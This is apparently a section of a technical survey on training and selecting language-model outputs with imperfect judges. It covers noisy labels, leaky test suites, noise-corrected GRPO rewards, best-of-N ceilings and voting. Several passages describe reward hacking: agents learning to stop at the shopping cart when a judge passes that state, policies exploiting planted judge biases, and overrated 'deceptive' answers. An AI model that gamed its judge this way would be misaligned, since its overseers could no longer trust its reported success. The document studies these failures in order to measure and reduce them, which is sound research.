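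The strongest evidence for cleaning data comes from a study of human errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected examples, and tested them on a corrected benchmark. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1% lower with the original examples. This drop is substantial, but the result also shows that models can learn something useful even when 62% of the examples are faulty. An algorithm designed to correct for noise did not reliably recover the lost accuracy.

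### Weak test suites

A weak test suite passes some wrong programs, but it normally passes correct ones too, so J is rarely negative for any single task, unlike with a wrong answer key. Zhang measured how weak test suites affect training in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks. In one condition, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass about 105 newer, automatically generated tests instead. Everything else was the same, and each condition had five runs of 400 steps.

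The model trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on 292 other tasks, which Zhang scored with the stronger tests in both conditions, its pass rate was only 0.20 points lower. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.42 points in its favour to 0.74 points against it, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The extra reward therefore greatly overstated what the model had learned, but the false passes did little detectable damage.

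The margin is wide relative to the gain from training. Training raised the pass rate by only about two points on average, so a loss of 0.74 points would be over a third of the gain. The experiment rules out severe damage, but a larger model that learns more in training could lose more.

The false passes' share of the rewarded programs also stayed about level throughout training. Zhang did not detect an increase in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

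One reason may be that the suites had no general flaw to exploit. Each one missed particular mistakes on particular tasks, and the untrained models already made most of these mistakes. Correct programs usually earned the same reward as faulty ones that passed, so the reward didn't favour the faulty ones. But in about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the stronger tests.

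### Auditing the tests before training

Zhang's audit predicts before training which tasks will produce false passes. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each task, and each program runs against both the weak and the strong tests. The task's leakiness score is the share of programs that fail the strong tests among those that pass the weak ones. If ten programs pass the weak tests and four of those fail the strong tests, the score is 0.4.

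The rank correlation between these scores and the later share of false passes was 0.80. It was 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 in the other two models. On the 77 training tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

A clean audit score is less informative. If the untrained model passes the weak tests only once in 16 attempts, that single program provides little evidence about the suite. Programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 tasks that the audit had scored as clean.

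The audit also requires a second, better check, which may itself have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes in the main experiment and confirmed only 48% as wrong programs. Many of the rest came from problems with the stronger tests, such as rejecting correct code or using inputs the task did not allow.

The audit predicts exposure to false passes but not the harm they will do. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training with the weak suite, but one of the other models did better. The audit also covers only mistakes the untrained model already makes, so it can miss a trick the policy learns later.

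### Which errors are likely to spread?

The results of the arithmetic, answer-key and test-suite experiments are compatible because the policy had to do something different in each to earn the false reward. In the arithmetic experiment, a single word worked on every question, so the models had a simple habit to learn. In the test-suite experiment, a gap in the tests let a particular bug earn reward on a particular task, and learning that bug brought no reward elsewhere. In the answer-key experiment, the wrong reference answers also differed from question to question, but the model already favoured them and the judge rejected the right answer, so accuracy fell even though there was no general trick to learn.

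In computer use, a judge that passes shopping tasks once the item is in the cart makes an error that could spread. The false reward is easy to reach because the agent has to fill the cart before any real purchase. Placing the order would also pass, but it takes more steps and offers more chances to fail, so training could teach the agent to stop early. A judge that misreads one unusual icon in one application is more like a leaky test suite. It may inflate the reward on a few tasks without changing how the agent behaves elsewhere.

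This comparison is an extrapolation, since Gupta and Joshi found no study that followed such errors through agent training. Timing is also hard to predict. In one experiment they review, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. A short trial run could therefore end before an exploitable error begins to spread. A developer can watch for this by periodically inspecting a fresh sample of passed attempts and checking whether the share of false passes is rising.

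## Can training correct for a judge whose error rates are known?

If a developer knows a judge's false positive and false negative rates, a simple formula can turn its verdicts into rewards that equal the true result on average. In GRPO, however, applying that formula with a single pair of rates has no effect, because the algorithm's normalisation cancels it. Published papers have still reported gains from corrections, but some of these gains probably come from larger updates or from chance.

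### Deriving the corrected reward

Let v be the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let r be the true result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failed attempt passes with probability FPR and a successful one with probability 1 − FNR, so the average verdict is

E[v | r] = FPR + J·r.

Solving for r gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (v − FPR) / J.

Suppose the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.1, so J is 0.7. A pass is then worth 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.143, and a fail is worth −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.286. Successful attempts pass 90% of the time and earn 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1 on average. Failed attempts pass 20% of the time and earn 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.

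Individual rewards are still wrong, and some are further from the truth than before. A failed attempt that the judge passes now earns 1.143 instead of 1. The gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail is always 1/J, so it widens as the judge gets worse. For failed attempts, the standard deviation of the corrected reward is √(FPR(1 − FPR)) / J.

| FPR | FNR | J | Pass | Fail | Standard deviation for failed attempts |
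|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.14 | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 2.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 4.97 |

When both error rates are 0.4, averaging out the noise takes about 18 times as many failed attempts as it does with the judge in the first row. When J is zero, the formula divides by zero.

The idea comes from supervised learning. El Mansouri and colleagues recount that in 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari showed how to transform a loss on noisy labels so that it equals the loss on clean labels on average, provided the error rates are known. Chowdhury and colleagues' debiased preference loss applies the same principle. In 2020, Wang, Liu and Li extended the principle to reinforcement learning with rewards that can take several values, using a confusion matrix that records how often each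 true reward is observed as each possible value.

### Why the correction cancels in GRPO

The corrected reward divides every verdict by J and subtracts the same constant, FPR/J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which the correction has also stretched by 1/J:

(r̂ᵢ − mean(r̂)) / std(r̂) = ((vᵢ − mean(v)) / J) / (std(v) / J) = (vᵢ − mean(v)) / std(v).

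For example, if the judge passes one output in a group of eight, the raw verdicts give that output an advantage of 2.65. With corrected rewards of 1.143 for a pass and −0.286 for a fail, the output is 1.25 above the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.472 again gives an advantage of 2.65.

The exception is a judge with a negative J. A standard deviation is never negative, so the correction reverses the sign of every advantage. This is appropriate for a judge that misleads more often than it informs, but swapping its passes and fails would have the same effect.

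Some developers use Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The correction then multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.43 in the example. This acts like a higher learning rate, although the Adam optimizer would largely undo it. If there is a KL penalty, the correction also weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Training on corrected rewards with a penalty weight of β has the same optimum as training on raw verdicts with a weight of βJ.

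### When a correction can matter

A correction can change which outputs training favours if the error rates differ between outputs in the same group. Suppose a judge has an FPR of 0.5 and an FNR of 0 on attempts that end in a confident report, and both rates are 0.1 on all other attempts. With raw verdicts, a failed attempt earns 0.5 on average with a confident report and 0.1 without one, so training encourages confident reports. The correction scores a pass as 1 and a fail as −1 for confident attempts, and as 1.125 and −0.125 for the others. Failed attempts of both kinds then earn zero on average. Normalising by the group's mean and standard deviation can't cancel this effect, because the correction rescales the two kinds of attempt differently.

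To use such a correction, the developer must know what influences the judge and label enough attempts with and without that influence. If the judge passes every confident attempt, right or wrong, J is zero for those attempts, and no correction can recover the missing information.

Differences between tasks matter less in GRPO because each group contains attempts at only one task, so even a separate correction for each task cancels. In Dr.GRPO, a task with a J of 0.35 would count twice as much after correction as one with a J of 0.7. On average, this evens out how fast the policy learns the two tasks, but it also amplifies the noisier verdicts.

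Discounting makes the subtracted constant matter. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives after T steps is multiplied by γᵀ. If γ is 0.99 and the FPR is 0.2, a failed attempt earns 0.18 on average from raw verdicts if it stops after 10 steps, and 0.12 if it stops after 50. A 50-step attempt with a 5% chance of success earns 0.14 on average, so giving up after 10 steps, with the chance of a false pass, has a higher expected reward. With corrected rewards, giving up earns zero on average and the longer attempt earns 0.03.

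The constant can also affect training that has no baseline. Training on raw verdicts reinforces attempts that pass and ignores the rest, while training on corrected rewards also discourages attempts that fail. Over many samples, both move the policy in the same direction on average, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the average policy gradient, but the results may differ in small batches or early in training. PPO is subject to similar effects until its learned baseline has adapted to the new rewards.

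### Backward and forward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for GRPO pipelines. The backward correction turns the verdict into an unbiased reward, as above. The forward correction, which needs only the FNR, reweights the terms of the policy gradient so that the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect judge.

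One pair of weights that achieves this is FNR for a pass and −(1 − FNR) for a fail. In the example, these are 0.1 and −0.9. Successful attempts then have an average weight of zero and failed attempts an average weight of −0.7, or −J. Training makes failures less likely, which makes successes more likely. These weights aren't divided by J, so they stay small even when the judge is poor. That fits the finding by Cai and colleagues that the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise.

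But these weights are only the verdict minus a constant, 1 − FNR, so subtracting the group's mean would cancel this correction too. The same is true of any method that gives every pass one value and every fail another. In GRPO, such a method can have an effect only if it comes after the normalisation or replaces part of it. Even then, it changes the size of the updates or the balance between reinforcing passes and discouraging fails, without adding information about which passes are false.

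Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved mathematical reasoning under artificial and real verifier noise. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as "effectively a change in learning rate", which agrees with the algebra. A fair test would therefore compare it with training on raw verdicts at a well-chosen learning rate.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues recognised the cancellation and proposed two ways to avoid it. For Dr.GRPO, they use the corrected reward directly. This multiplies the advantages by 1/J, which restores the average gradient that a perfect judge would give. For GRPO, they also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under the true rewards. To get this estimate, they take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part that the judge's errors are expected to add, and take the square root.

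The GRPO version of the correction does not cancel out, because the ratio between the two standard deviations varies from group to group. The correction changes how much each group counts, but within a group it still favours every passed output over every failed one. With five outputs per prompt, as in the paper's experiments, and the error rates from the example, it doubles the update from a group with one pass and enlarges the others by 15 to 26%. However, when all five outputs are wrong, this judge still passes one of them on average. The variance estimate is also unstable in such small groups. At the error rates of one reward model used in the paper, four passes out of five give a negative variance. The algorithm replaces it with a small positive constant, which can make the update very large.

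On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the largest improvement came with artificial noise. At an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, the Dr.GRPO correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5%. With existing reward models as judges, the correction added at most 6.7 points, as the table shows.

| Policy | Judge (FPR, FNR) | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.22, 0.32) | 72.6% | 74.9% |
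| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM (0.02, 0.39) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.22, 0.32) | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM (0.02, 0.39) | 52.5% | 59.2% |

For programming, the judge had a false positive rate of 0.53 and a false negative rate of 0.23. The correction raised Qwen's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

Noise can lower the final success rate when training includes a KL penalty, but the penalty weight in these experiments was only 0.01. At that weight, El Mansouri and colleagues' equation gives a final success rate near 100% for any problem the model sometimes solves at the start, even with a J of 0.1. The losses after ten passes through the data are therefore more likely to come from slow learning, which larger updates could speed up. Adam should cancel much of the change in scale, but El Mansouri and colleagues did not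 compare the correction with training on raw verdicts at a higher learning rate or with a weaker penalty.

The main experiments did not use clipping, the usual limit on update size. A shorter experiment tested how the correction interacts with clipping by training Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps with artificial noise and PPO's standard clipping limits.

| FPR, FNR | Neither | Clipping only | Correction only | Both |
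|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 51.3% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 47.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 41.8% | 48.5% | 47.4% | 56.2% |

Clipping alone helped about as much as the correction alone, and together they did best. With much tighter clipping, the correction raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points and, at the highest noise level, lowered it by 1.2. This is consistent with the correction working by enlarging updates, since tight clipping keeps larger updates from having much effect.

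Chance also makes the smaller gains hard to interpret. In one GRPO experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected only the rewards and kept the usual division by the standard deviation, which by their own proof should make no difference. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one judge and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The fall must therefore come from chance or a detail of the software, although they take it as confirmation that the variance also needs correcting. In the same experiment, the full correction improved on raw verdicts by 2.7 and 2.8 points, less than the 3.7-point fall. All the runs used a single random seed.

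In another case, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B scored higher when trained with corrected verdicts (71.0%) than with error-free ones (65.7%). Recovering the clean gradient cannot explain this advantage. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, helping the model generalise.

### A test on desktop agents

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan applied the corrected reward to an agent that operates macOS, Windows and Linux. The judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, received only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated the judge's error rates separately for each operating system and trained the agent, UI-TARS, with PPO. They compared one agent trained on all three systems with separate agents for each. The table shows the share of benchmark tasks solved.

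| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Shared agent, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Shared agent, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The separate agents gained an average of 5.1 percentage points from the correction. On OSWorld, success rose from 28.3% to 43.2%, but training on the judge's uncorrected verdicts accounted for 13.5 of those 14.9 points. The Linux judge rejected about half of the successful attempts and passed about a quarter of the failed ones, a J of only 0.23, yet its verdicts were still useful for training without correction.

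Sumyk and Kosovan attribute the extra gain to removing the bias that the judge's errors introduce. If so, the correction should matter most for the shared agent, where it differs across the three systems and can change how much each one counts. For a separate agent, the correction uses the same formula on every attempt, so it only rescales and shifts the rewards. But the average gain was smaller for the shared agent (1.6 points) than for the separate ones (5.1 points).

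Sumyk and Kosovan note that changing the scale and the constant should not affect a policy gradient on average, although it can affect stability in practice. Their rewards also include a discount, so raw verdicts may have encouraged agents to stop early. The correction would remove this bias, but the effect is small if γ is close to 1. The correction may also have given PPO a better step size, or the difference may be due to chance, since the paper gives one success rate per setup without repeated runs. Repeating the raw-verdict runs with rewards rescaled to match the corrected ones would help separate these explanations.

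### Estimating the error rates

All of these corrections need at least one error rate, which developers usually estimate from a sample of attempts with trusted labels. The FPR estimate uses only the failed attempts in the sample, and the FNR estimate uses only the successful ones. If people label 200 random attempts by an agent that succeeds 15% of the time, they will find about 30 successes. If both true rates are 0.2, the standard error is 0.03 for the estimated FPR and 0.07 for the estimated FNR, and the 95% interval for J runs from about 0.45 to 0.75.

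More labels are needed as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by J. El Mansouri and colleagues derive a cautious bound on the number needed to be 95% sure that the estimate of J is within 10% of its true value. The bound is about 2,400 labelled successes and 2,400 labelled failures when J is 0.6, and about 22,000 of each when J is 0.2. Their mathematics experiments used 747 of each. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their tasks for calibration, or 840 per operating system.

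The same rates can also correct a measured success rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests, is

estimated success rate = (share passed − FPR) / J,

which is the average corrected reward. The judge from the first section, with both rates at 0.2, passed 29% of attempts, and (0.29 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives the true success rate of 15%.

This estimator fails if the rates have changed since calibration. Suppose the agent's success rate rises to 60% and the judge's FPR to 0.5, as in the earlier example of an improving policy. The judge now passes 68% of attempts, and the old rates give an estimated success rate of 80%. The formula always turns a higher pass rate into a higher estimate, so it can't be used to detect that the policy has started to exploit the judge.

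Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by measuring the judge's bias on a freshly labelled random sample of current attempts. It generalises the bias correction that Dorner and colleagues analysed. If the judge passes 68% of all attempts, and its pass rate in the sample is 8 percentage points higher than the human pass rate, the corrected estimate of the overall pass rate is 60%. This works even if the judge's errors follow a pattern, but it corrects only the average and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

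The attempts used for calibration also have to resemble the policy's own attempts. El Mansouri and colleagues created their failures by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. Planted errors may be much easier or harder for a judge to detect than a policy's own mistakes, so the FPR of 0.02 for AceMath-7B-RM may not hold in training. This mismatch matters less for Dr.GRPO, because subtracting the mean removes the FPR from the numerator and an error in J changes only the scale. It would matter more for a correction that uses different rates for different kinds of output.

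Cai and colleagues update the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This can recover correct answers such as 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. The method suits rule-based checkers because they often reject correct answers over formatting. Desktop judges both reject correct work and accept incorrect work, so a developer would also need to recheck passes. The second model might also make the same mistakes as the first.

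### Errors that depend on the question

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction under conditions that should have favoured it. They replaced half of the reference answers in a mathematics dataset with wrong ones and gave the algorithm the true error rates. They also tried four other variants of GRPO, including Dr.GRPO and methods that adjust clipping or that skip groups whose outputs all receive the same reward.

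None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark. All scored 3.1 to 7.3% below plain GRPO trained on correct answers, and none solved more problems when allowed several attempts. On database questions with real annotation errors, the forward correction again did not consistently improve results, and it made GPT-OSS-120B clearly worse. Models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on corrected data.

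These corrections assume that the judge's error rates are the same on every question, which isn't true when some reference answers are wrong. Suppose half of the reference answers are wrong, and the FPR and FNR averaged over all questions are 0.1 and 0.5. J is then 0.4, so the corrected reward is 2.25 for a pass and −0.25 for a fail. On a question with a wrong reference answer, every right answer gets −0.25, and a wrong answer that matches the reference gets 2.25. On the other questions, right answers get 2.25. If right answers are equally common on both kinds of question, their average reward is 1, as the theory predicts, but the policy still learns the wrong answer wherever the reference is wrong.

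Zhu and Kang did not test the backward correction or the method of El Mansouri and colleagues, but neither uses information about which reference answers are wrong. To correct the rewards properly, a developer would need the error rates for each question. Estimating them for a question with a wrong reference answer means finding out that the answer is wrong, and the developer can then replace it.

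## How should a system select and retry when its judge can be wrong?

When the policy is fixed, the judge limits how much extra attempts can help. If a system keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer, its success rate approaches the judge's precision on that task. Random errors mostly slow training, because they average out over many updates, but selection usually relies on one verdict per answer, so even random errors limit the result.

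### The success rate of best-of-N

Suppose a system draws N answers to one task, has a pass/fail judge check each one, and returns a random accepted answer. If the judge accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct. The chance that an answer is correct and the judge accepts it is a = p(1 − FNR). The chance that the judge accepts an answer, correct or not, is s = a + (1 − p)FPR.

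The judge rejects all N answers with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. Otherwise the system returns an accepted answer, which is correct with probability a/s, so

success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to mixtures of several models. For a policy that is right 10% of the time and a judge whose FPR and FNR are both 0.1, a is 0.09 and s is 0.18.

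| Samples | At least one is correct | The returned answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

With a single sample, the judge makes the result slightly worse because it sometimes rejects a correct answer when there is no other to choose. Iyengar found a larger loss with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. When the agent had one attempt, discarding patches that a model judge scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

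The formula assumes that, for a given task, each answer and its verdict are independent of the others. This assumption fails if the samples are near-copies. The formula also has to use the rates for the specific task rather than averages across tasks. If the policy above solves half of its tasks 20% of the time and the other half never, it is right 10% of the time on average, as before, but the highest success rate it can reach falls from 50% to 35%. Such differences are common. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time, but the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

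### The ceiling

As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, which is the judge's precision. Reducing false positives raises this limit most. In the example, halving the false positive rate raises it from 50% to 67%, while removing every false negative raises it only to 53%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, gave an early demonstration of the ceiling. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The original unit tests served as the judge, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could bring those models up to its single-attempt accuracy.

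A wrong program can also be worse for its user than no program. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only when precision is above c / (1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. For a single task, further attempts always help if precision is above that level and hurt if it is below. A mixed set of tasks can have a best number of attempts, because easy tasks produce an accepted answer early and later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where accepted answers are more often wrong. With c = 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that five attempts or fewer were best for all four models in their comparison, even if computation was free.

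Stroebl and colleagues also report that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar reports that stronger models do, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication but measures the share of wrong programs that pass (the FPR), while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. With Iyengar's two rates and no false negatives, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass.

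### Choosing a threshold

A judge that gives scores has no single pair of error rates, because the developer chooses the score at which an answer passes. The best threshold depends on how many attempts the system can afford. For the same 10% policy:

| Samples | Lenient threshold (FPR 0.1, FNR 0.1) | Strict threshold (FPR 0.01, FNR 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 43% | 39% |
| 20 | 49% | 60% |
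| No limit | 50% | 85% |

The strict threshold rejects half of the correct answers, but a large enough sample usually contains another correct one. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's planning method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyse all thresholds together through the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every threshold, this curve plots the share of correct answers that the judge accepts against the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The strictest thresholds lie near the origin. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, the success rate of an ever stricter threshold approaches

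mp / (mp + 1 − p).

For the 10% policy, this limit is 50% if m is 9 and 80% if m is 36. If some correct answers score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%. As N grows, returning the highest-scoring of N answers approaches the same limit.

Sampling until an answer clears the threshold is at least as accurate as taking the highest-scoring of N answers for the same average number of samples, provided the curve is concave, meaning that a higher score never indicates a lower chance of being correct. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, the advantage was visible at small sample counts and disappeared at larger ones. However, the threshold method needs an unpredictable number of samples, and the system cannot easily draw them in parallel.

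It is also hard to predict the ceiling from a small trial. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where p is the accuracy of a single sample and A is the area under the whole ROC curve, which equals the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. The ceiling depends only on the curve near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at small N are compatible with very different limits, including perfect accuracy. On one grade-school problem, they found that several judges gave almost the same accuracy up to three samples and then diverged.

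*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) connects the ceiling to Youden's J. It compares a real selector with an ideal one that knows the true results but can move only a limited distance from the policy's distribution of answers. The real selector's improvement is αJ times the ideal improvement, where α depends on the limit and on how often the judge accepts. When the limit doesn't bind, α is p/s. For the 10% policy, the ideal improvement is 90 percentage points and αJ is (0.1 / 0.18) × 0.8 = 0.44, so the real selector gains 40 points and reaches the 50% ceiling.

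When the limit is tight, loosening it widens the gap between the real selector and the ideal one, because the ideal one improves faster. In a middle range, the gap can narrow somewhat if the judge accepts fewer answers than are truly correct. Beyond that range, the gap stays constant.

### When the highest score is a bad choice

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can become less accurate with more samples if a few wrong answers score higher than the correct ones. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are correct and score 0.9, 1% are wrong but score 1.0, and the rest score zero. With N samples, the system succeeds if it draws at least one correct answer and no wrong answer that scores 1.0, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.89ᴺ. This is 59% for 10 samples and peaks at about 73% for 23, but falls to 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. The success rate of a system that returned a random answer scoring at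 least 0.9 would approach 91% as the number of samples grows.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. Let ε² be the average squared error of the judge's scores over the policy's answers, and let C measure how rarely the policy produces the good answers. With scores between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the good answers by at most

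C/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the judge badly overrates. The best N balances the two, but it varies by prompt and the developer rarely knows it.

Their remedy is pessimistic selection, which limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of selection:

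1. The system draws N answers and scores them.
2. It finds a cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals a constant β that the developer has chosen.
3. It goes through a set of answers and accepts each one above the cutoff with probability (score − λ) / (highest possible score − λ). It returns the first one it accepts.

In the example, a β of 0.05 gives a cutoff of about 0.45. The system then accepts every deceptive answer and 82% of the correct ones, but correct answers are ten times as common as deceptive ones, so it returns a correct answer 89% of the time however large N becomes. With a β of 0.001, only deceptive answers clear the cutoff, and with a β of 0.5, the system accepts so many incorrect answers that it returns a correct one only 26% of the time.

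For a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most about √(Cε²). Huang and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible in general. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N guarantees only that the shortfall is at most about the cube root of Cε². If Cε² is 0.01, the two bounds are 0.10 and 0.22, ignoring constants.

The experimental gains were less consistent. With 8,192 samples per grade-school problem and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimistic selection 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not significant. The comparison also favoured pessimistic selection, because the team tuned β but not N. The theory predicts little advantage over a well-tuned best-of-N when answers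 are simply right or wrong. Pessimistic selection therefore mainly protects against drawing too many samples with a poor judge.

### Repeated and varied verdicts

A system can also take a majority vote of several verdicts on the same answer. As with votes among annotators, this reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If each verdict has an FPR and FNR of 0.2 and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three cuts both rates to 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. This raises the ceiling for the 10% policy from 31% to 49%, whereas fully shared errors would leave it at 31%. Real judges fall in between. For example, if 10% of wrong answers pass every judge and each judge independently passes 11% of the rest, a single verdict has an FPR of 0.2. Three votes reduce it only to 0.13, and no number of votes brings it below 0.1.

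Majority voting can even lower precision. Let F₁ and T₁ be the shares of wrong and correct answers that one verdict passes, and Fₖ and Tₖ the shares that a majority of k passes. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling exactly when Fₖ/F₁ is greater than Tₖ/T₁. The paper tested this with nine verdicts, each from a model judge drawn at random from eight. On MATH-500, voting raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, a smaller relative increase, and success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples.

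Verdicts based on different kinds of evidence are less likely to share errors. *T1* (2025) adds a tool-based check to filter out wrong solutions. It proves, for a toy task with two equally likely answers, that catching more wrong answers makes best-of-N more accurate. If an answer must pass two independent checks, each with false positive and false negative rates of 0.2, the combined false positive rate falls to 0.04 but the false negative rate rises to 0.36.

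When a verifier checks a computer-use task more than once, the first check can change what the second is meant to inspect. *Agentic Reward Modeling* avoids this by restricting the verifier to reading files and pages during repeated checks, so several checks can run in sequence on the same machine without restoring it each time.

### Voting among answers and abstaining

When answers are short enough to compare, the system can pick the policy's most common answer. This needs no judge, but it fails if that answer is wrong. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the accuracy of majority voting levelled off at about 43%, although 98% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the samples. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a strong judge can find correct but rare answers that a vote would miss.

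Weighted voting combines an answer's frequency with the judge's scores by adding up the scores for each distinct answer. Suppose that among eight samples, answer A appears four times with a score of 0.3, B three times with 0.8, and C once with 0.95. A majority vote picks A and best-of-N picks C, while weighted voting picks B, with a total of 2.4. One overrated sample is less likely to decide the result than under best-of-N. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), weighted voting beat both alternatives on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition whenever a small model drew at least eight samples per problem. It does not help when a wrong answer is both common and highly scored. Computer-use attempts are harder to combine, because two successful attempts can leave different files or take different routes.

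The system can also decline to answer. By the rule above, it should do so when the chance of being right is below c / (1 + c). *Critique to Verify* (2025) estimates this chance by having a judge write several critiques of each sample. A sample's score is the share of critiques in which the judge marks it correct. The system weights each sample's vote by its score and abstains if the winning answer's average score is below a threshold.

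The threshold is reliable only if the scores of selected answers match how often those answers are right. Selection makes this harder because it favours answers whose scores are too high. In the example with deceptive answers, a system that takes the highest of 100 scores returns an answer with a perfect score 63% of the time, and all of these answers are wrong. For this reason, *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) measures calibration on the selected answers as well as on all samples. Abstaining when the judge is merely uncertain can also reject correct answers, as VeriCUA's missed successes showed.

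### More samples or more checks?

Every extra check uses computation that could have produced another sample. Suppose a sample and a verdict each cost one unit, and the judge makes independent errors at a rate of 0.1. The 10% policy then has these options:

| Budget | One verdict per sample | Three verdicts per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 4 samples, 27% success | 2 samples, 18% success |
| 40 units | 20 samples, 49% success | 10 samples, 58% success |

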